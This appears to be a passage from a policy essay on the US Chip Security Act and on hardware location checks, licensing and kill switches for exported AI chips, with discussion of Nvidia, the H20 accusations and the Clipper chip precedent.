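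That provision would not let anyone stop a chip, but the bill also told the department to study further mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could mean slowing or disabling them. The department would have to require any mechanisms it judged appropriate on exported chips within another two years. A disabling mechanism could therefore have become mandatory about three years after the bill became law, without another vote in Congress. The department would first have to consider whether each mechanism slowed chips down or created new vulnerabilities, and what it would cost someone to defeat it on a large scale.

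The bill accepted software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, so it did not require a secure coprocessor. A July 2025 draft, U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), made this flexibility more explicit by listing acceptable mechanisms, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and "ping" checks that estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a message. In August 2025, Representative Bill Huizenga, the lead sponsor in the House, proposed an amendment that would extend the deadline from 180 days to a year.

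The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by a vote of 42–0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. It keeps the list of options and the one-year deadline, and requires a mechanism for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits on the list are "periodic" and need not be random, so an owner could prepare for them, as the smuggler in CNAS's Malaysian example did.

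In July 2026, supporters moved to add the bill and two other export-control bills to the annual defence authorisation act, which Congress almost always passes. China's government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the chip bills for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Around the same time, lawmakers asked Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang whether he had knowingly helped chips reach China.

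On 8 December, the chair of the House Armed Services Committee published the final text of the defence bill, which included all three chip bills. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final text, and the president would still have to sign it.

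The South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) describes the final text as requiring a mechanism for verifying whether data-centre AI chips sold abroad have been diverted. This could cover chips that Korean companies buy, as well as those going to riskier destinations. The text also requires companies from China and other countries of concern to get US permission before using large amounts of advanced computing overseas through the cloud. A location check could not enforce that rule, because a Chinese company can rent accelerators in Malaysia without any chip leaving the location its export licence allows.

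### How far a location check can be trusted

Ping checks use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. The round trip gives an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds. The chip's owner could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away.

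The owner's best option for evading the check is to have a different machine near the server respond in the chip's place. That machine would need the chip's signing key, so the check is only as reliable as the protection of that key. TEE.fail showed that this protection can be cheap to defeat on some servers.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares location-checking methods on their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It favours a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, over alternatives such as video inspections or having owners send chips in by post. Inspections are harder to scale, so pings become more cost-effective as the number of chips grows.

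CSET gives location checks qualified support. It expects them to give investigators leads and impose costs on smugglers, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but says their serious shortcomings have received too little attention in the debate. It recommends letting companies try different methods before the government settles on one. It also wants a certified third party to run the servers and a single body to keep track of where each chip should be, even after resale.

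Errors matter much less if a failed check leads to an inspection than if it disables the chip. Suppose 500,000 chips are abroad and smugglers have diverted 2% of them, all of which stop responding. If 1% of the other 490,000 also stop responding because of repairs or network faults, the 14,900 unresponsive chips would give investigators a very good list of leads, since about two-thirds of them would be diverted. But if every failed check disabled the chip, 4,900 chips would shut down even though their owners had done nothing wrong.

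### What Nvidia can already do

The bill's sponsors argued from the start that the technology existed. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the House version, as saying that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

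Nvidia belongs to the association, but Foster says the company's representatives told him privately that chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his November interview with MIT Technology Review. Foster recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

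Foster's account is plausible, but he advocates for the bill and is describing an unrecorded conversation. The two statements may also refer to different tasks. Nvidia could easily have its chips answer a ping, but the association might reasonably doubt that every company could build a check that withstands tampering. The association's word "infeasible" is harder to justify for a law that accepts on-site audits, although auditing every data centre would be expensive.

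In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that customers can choose to install on their own servers. It sends readings to an online dashboard that shows each GPU's power use, workload, temperature, memory traffic, errors and software configuration, grouped by location. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. Nvidia says the software can only read from the GPU and cannot change its settings.

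A smuggler would not install optional tracking software. To make it compulsory, a regulator would need a penalty for chips that stop reporting. The regulator could penalise the exporter or the owner, as for a missed audit, but that would not disable a smuggled chip in a hidden data centre. Disabling it would require a chip that does not run without a recent valid report, which would make reporting a form of licensing.

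Foster told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. The table compares this bill with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Does the chip report? | Does it need a licence to run? | Does it need a kill switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, main requirement | In the first version, its location; later versions accept audits instead | No | No |
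| Foster's planned bill | Not specified | Yes | No |
| CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* | Yes, through attestation | Yes | No |
| *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* | Only random numbers for the next licence | Yes | No |
| FlexHEG | Yes, through attestation | Yes, or rules that expire | No |
| Fleet Intelligence | Yes, if the customer installs it | No | No |

None of these proposals depends on a kill switch. Even the "off-switches" in Petrie's 2025 design turn a chip off only by letting its allowance run out. Opponents still have a reason to bring up kill switches, because the bill's original study provision did not rule one out.

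### The H20 accusations

In July 2025 the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a reduced-performance accelerator designed for the Chinese market. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the chip and to provide documents. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features on exported chips, although Congress had not yet voted on any such requirement. It also cited claims by unnamed American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

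A bill that would require tracking in future was weak evidence that the H20 already had it, and the regulator published no technical findings. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. It controls the signed firmware on its GPUs, so it could write a release that required a licence, but someone would have to install that release. As with the accusations against Intel, outsiders could neither confirm a back door nor rule one out.

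Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20. They also wanted Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, so it is hard to tell how much security concerns motivated them. Nvidia came under suspicion even though no law required it to track its chips.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded on 5 August 2025 in a company blog post, published in English and Chinese, that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that any secret way into a chip is bad because attackers will eventually find it, and that a permanent control built into hardware creates a single point of failure. Some supporters of kill switches had compared them to the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Reber rejected the comparison because those are optional software features that the user controls.

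This argument is strong against a hidden mechanism or one that accepts commands, but much weaker against a published location check. Nvidia also announced Fleet Intelligence only four months later. The announcement is consistent with the argument because customers can choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence, but together they suggest that Nvidia mainly objects to compulsion.

### Testing the comparison with the Clipper chip

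Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the White House announced in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while still letting the police listen. The government would hold a copy of each chip's secret key, split between two agencies, and the police could obtain both halves with legal authorisation. At the start of each call, the chip sent a short block of data that let anyone holding the chip's secret key recover the encryption key for that call.

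Civil-liberties groups and technology companies objected, and few people bought the devices. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the police access. The receiving chip checked the block of data with only a 16-bit checksum, so a forged block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could find a forged block that passed by trial and error in under an hour, and then make calls that the police could not decrypt. The government had given up on the chip by 1996.

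The comparison with the Clipper chip exaggerates the privacy risk of a licence. Someone who stole the Clipper keys could decrypt private calls, including recordings of old ones. An AI chip can check a licence with only a public key, so stealing the regulator's private key would not reveal any of the owner's data. The owner risks losing the use of the chip instead. Location records raise a privacy problem because they could show competitors or foreign governments where a company keeps its computers, but they would not contain its models.

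Clipper's other failings are more relevant. Its encryption algorithm was secret, so buyers had to trust the NSA, much as the owner of a closed coprocessor has to trust its maker. Blaze's discovery is also a warning to regulators, because he attacked the system as a user who wanted to escape the rule while keeping the benefits of the device, and the owner of a licensed accelerator would want the same. Clipper's buyers could also choose encryption products without police access, most of which could be made anywhere. Advanced accelerators come from very few suppliers, and as long as that remains true, a restricted AI chip is easier to sell than Clipper was.

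### What enforcement on the chip could achieve

The most immediate argument for remote disabling is smuggling. CSET considers it indisputable that smugglers are diverting AI chips to countries including China, though nobody knows how many. The Business Times reports that US prosecutors have been looking into whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, was involved in smuggling. The company denies wrongdoing. Location checks could help expose a case like this, but the chips may be beyond investigators' reach by the time they act. An expiring licence would also reduce what a smuggler could earn, because buyers would pay much less for a chip that might stop working within weeks.

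Another hope is that on-chip controls could replace broader bans. In a January 2024 working paper, RAND explored exempting chips with suitable built-in limits from US export controls. One idea was a licence the chip could check offline. Another would let each chip communicate at high speed only with a fixed set of others, so that buyers could not combine small purchases into a supercomputer. The original Chip Security Act also suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries, and it called for the Commerce Department to recommend more flexible rules for chips with approved mechanisms.

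So far Congress has added tracking without much of that relief. The defence bill pairs the Chip Security Act with the AI Overwatch Act, which aims to block sales to China of accelerators as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. Customers in allied countries could therefore be subject to tracking, while any relief would depend on later decisions by the Commerce Department.

International agreements are the strongest long-term reason for going beyond location checks. If two rival states agreed to limit AI training, each would want evidence of what the other's chips were doing. A chip's location doesn't show that, so they would need attestation, and perhaps enforcement by the chips themselves. But rival states would also have the most reason to distrust a control designed by the other side, so an export enforcement scheme run only by the United States would be a poor starting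 point for a treaty.

### The case against it

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks would make American chips less secure, which would affect every country that relies on them. The record of management engines supports the general concern, though a function that only signs a random number needs far less code than Intel's AMT. The danger grows with the function's power over the chip. A flaw in a location check might let someone fake a location or crash the function, while a flaw in a kill switch could stop a country's AI data centres.

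Whoever holds the licensing key could also abuse it, even if the mechanism had no security flaw. The United States blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, but this affected only new purchases. If the chips had needed monthly licences, a similar decision could have stopped machines that customers had already paid for and built businesses around. Requiring several signers, or guaranteeing a baseline of computation that nobody can revoke, would reduce this risk, but a scheme run by one government under its own export law would probably have neither.

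The commercial argument against tracking and remote disabling is that customers who fear them will buy chips elsewhere. Nvidia has an obvious interest in making this argument. In 2025, with White House backing, it led a successful lobbying campaign to remove another export-control measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. The argument is stronger for some customers than for others. A company in an allied country that needs the fastest accelerators may tolerate a location check, especially if all the leading suppliers have one. A state that fears sanctions has much more reason to accept slower chips that no foreign government can turn off. If enough buyers made that choice, the United States would lose both the sales and the ability to enforce rules through its chips.

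These objections are much weaker against location reporting than against licensing. Reporting gives a government information that exporters are already supposed to have, and a mistake usually leads only to an investigation. Licensing needs better hardware and stronger limits on the regulator before a cautious buyer should accept it. A kill switch adds a serious risk of sabotage and does little against a smuggler who stays offline, so there is little reason to build one.

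### How ready the technology is

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or limiting AI computation into four grades. Mechanisms in the highest grade, "currently deployable", have working systems or functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built.

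| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| Monitoring electricity use | Currently deployable for finding large clusters; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Classifying workloads | Currently deployable with cooperative operators; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
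| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D |

The methods available now do not involve new hardware, and each has a gap. Billing records miss companies that own their data centres. A customer who fails one cloud company's identity check can split the work among several others. Inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone, and nobody has published figures for how often it would mislead them.

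Circuits already on the chips may offer a cheaper way to count operations. RAND found that the H100 has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and traffic between chips, and suggested adding logic that would stop the chip when it reached a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the least expensive approach but the weakest against a hostile owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. The paper suggests using the counters first to enforce domestic rules, where operators mostly cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for situations that need more assurance.

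Ansari takes CNAS's estimate of the development time and adds 4 years for the chips to spread widely. Counting from April 2026, that would put widespread enforcement between late 2031 and spring 2034. Ansari warns that the opportunity to impose these controls may not last that long, because they depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and other countries are trying to make their own. If the Chip Security Act becomes law with the one-year deadline in the House committee's version, the first location checks or audits would start by the end of 2027, years before most accelerators could enforce a licence against an owner able to tamper with them in a laboratory.
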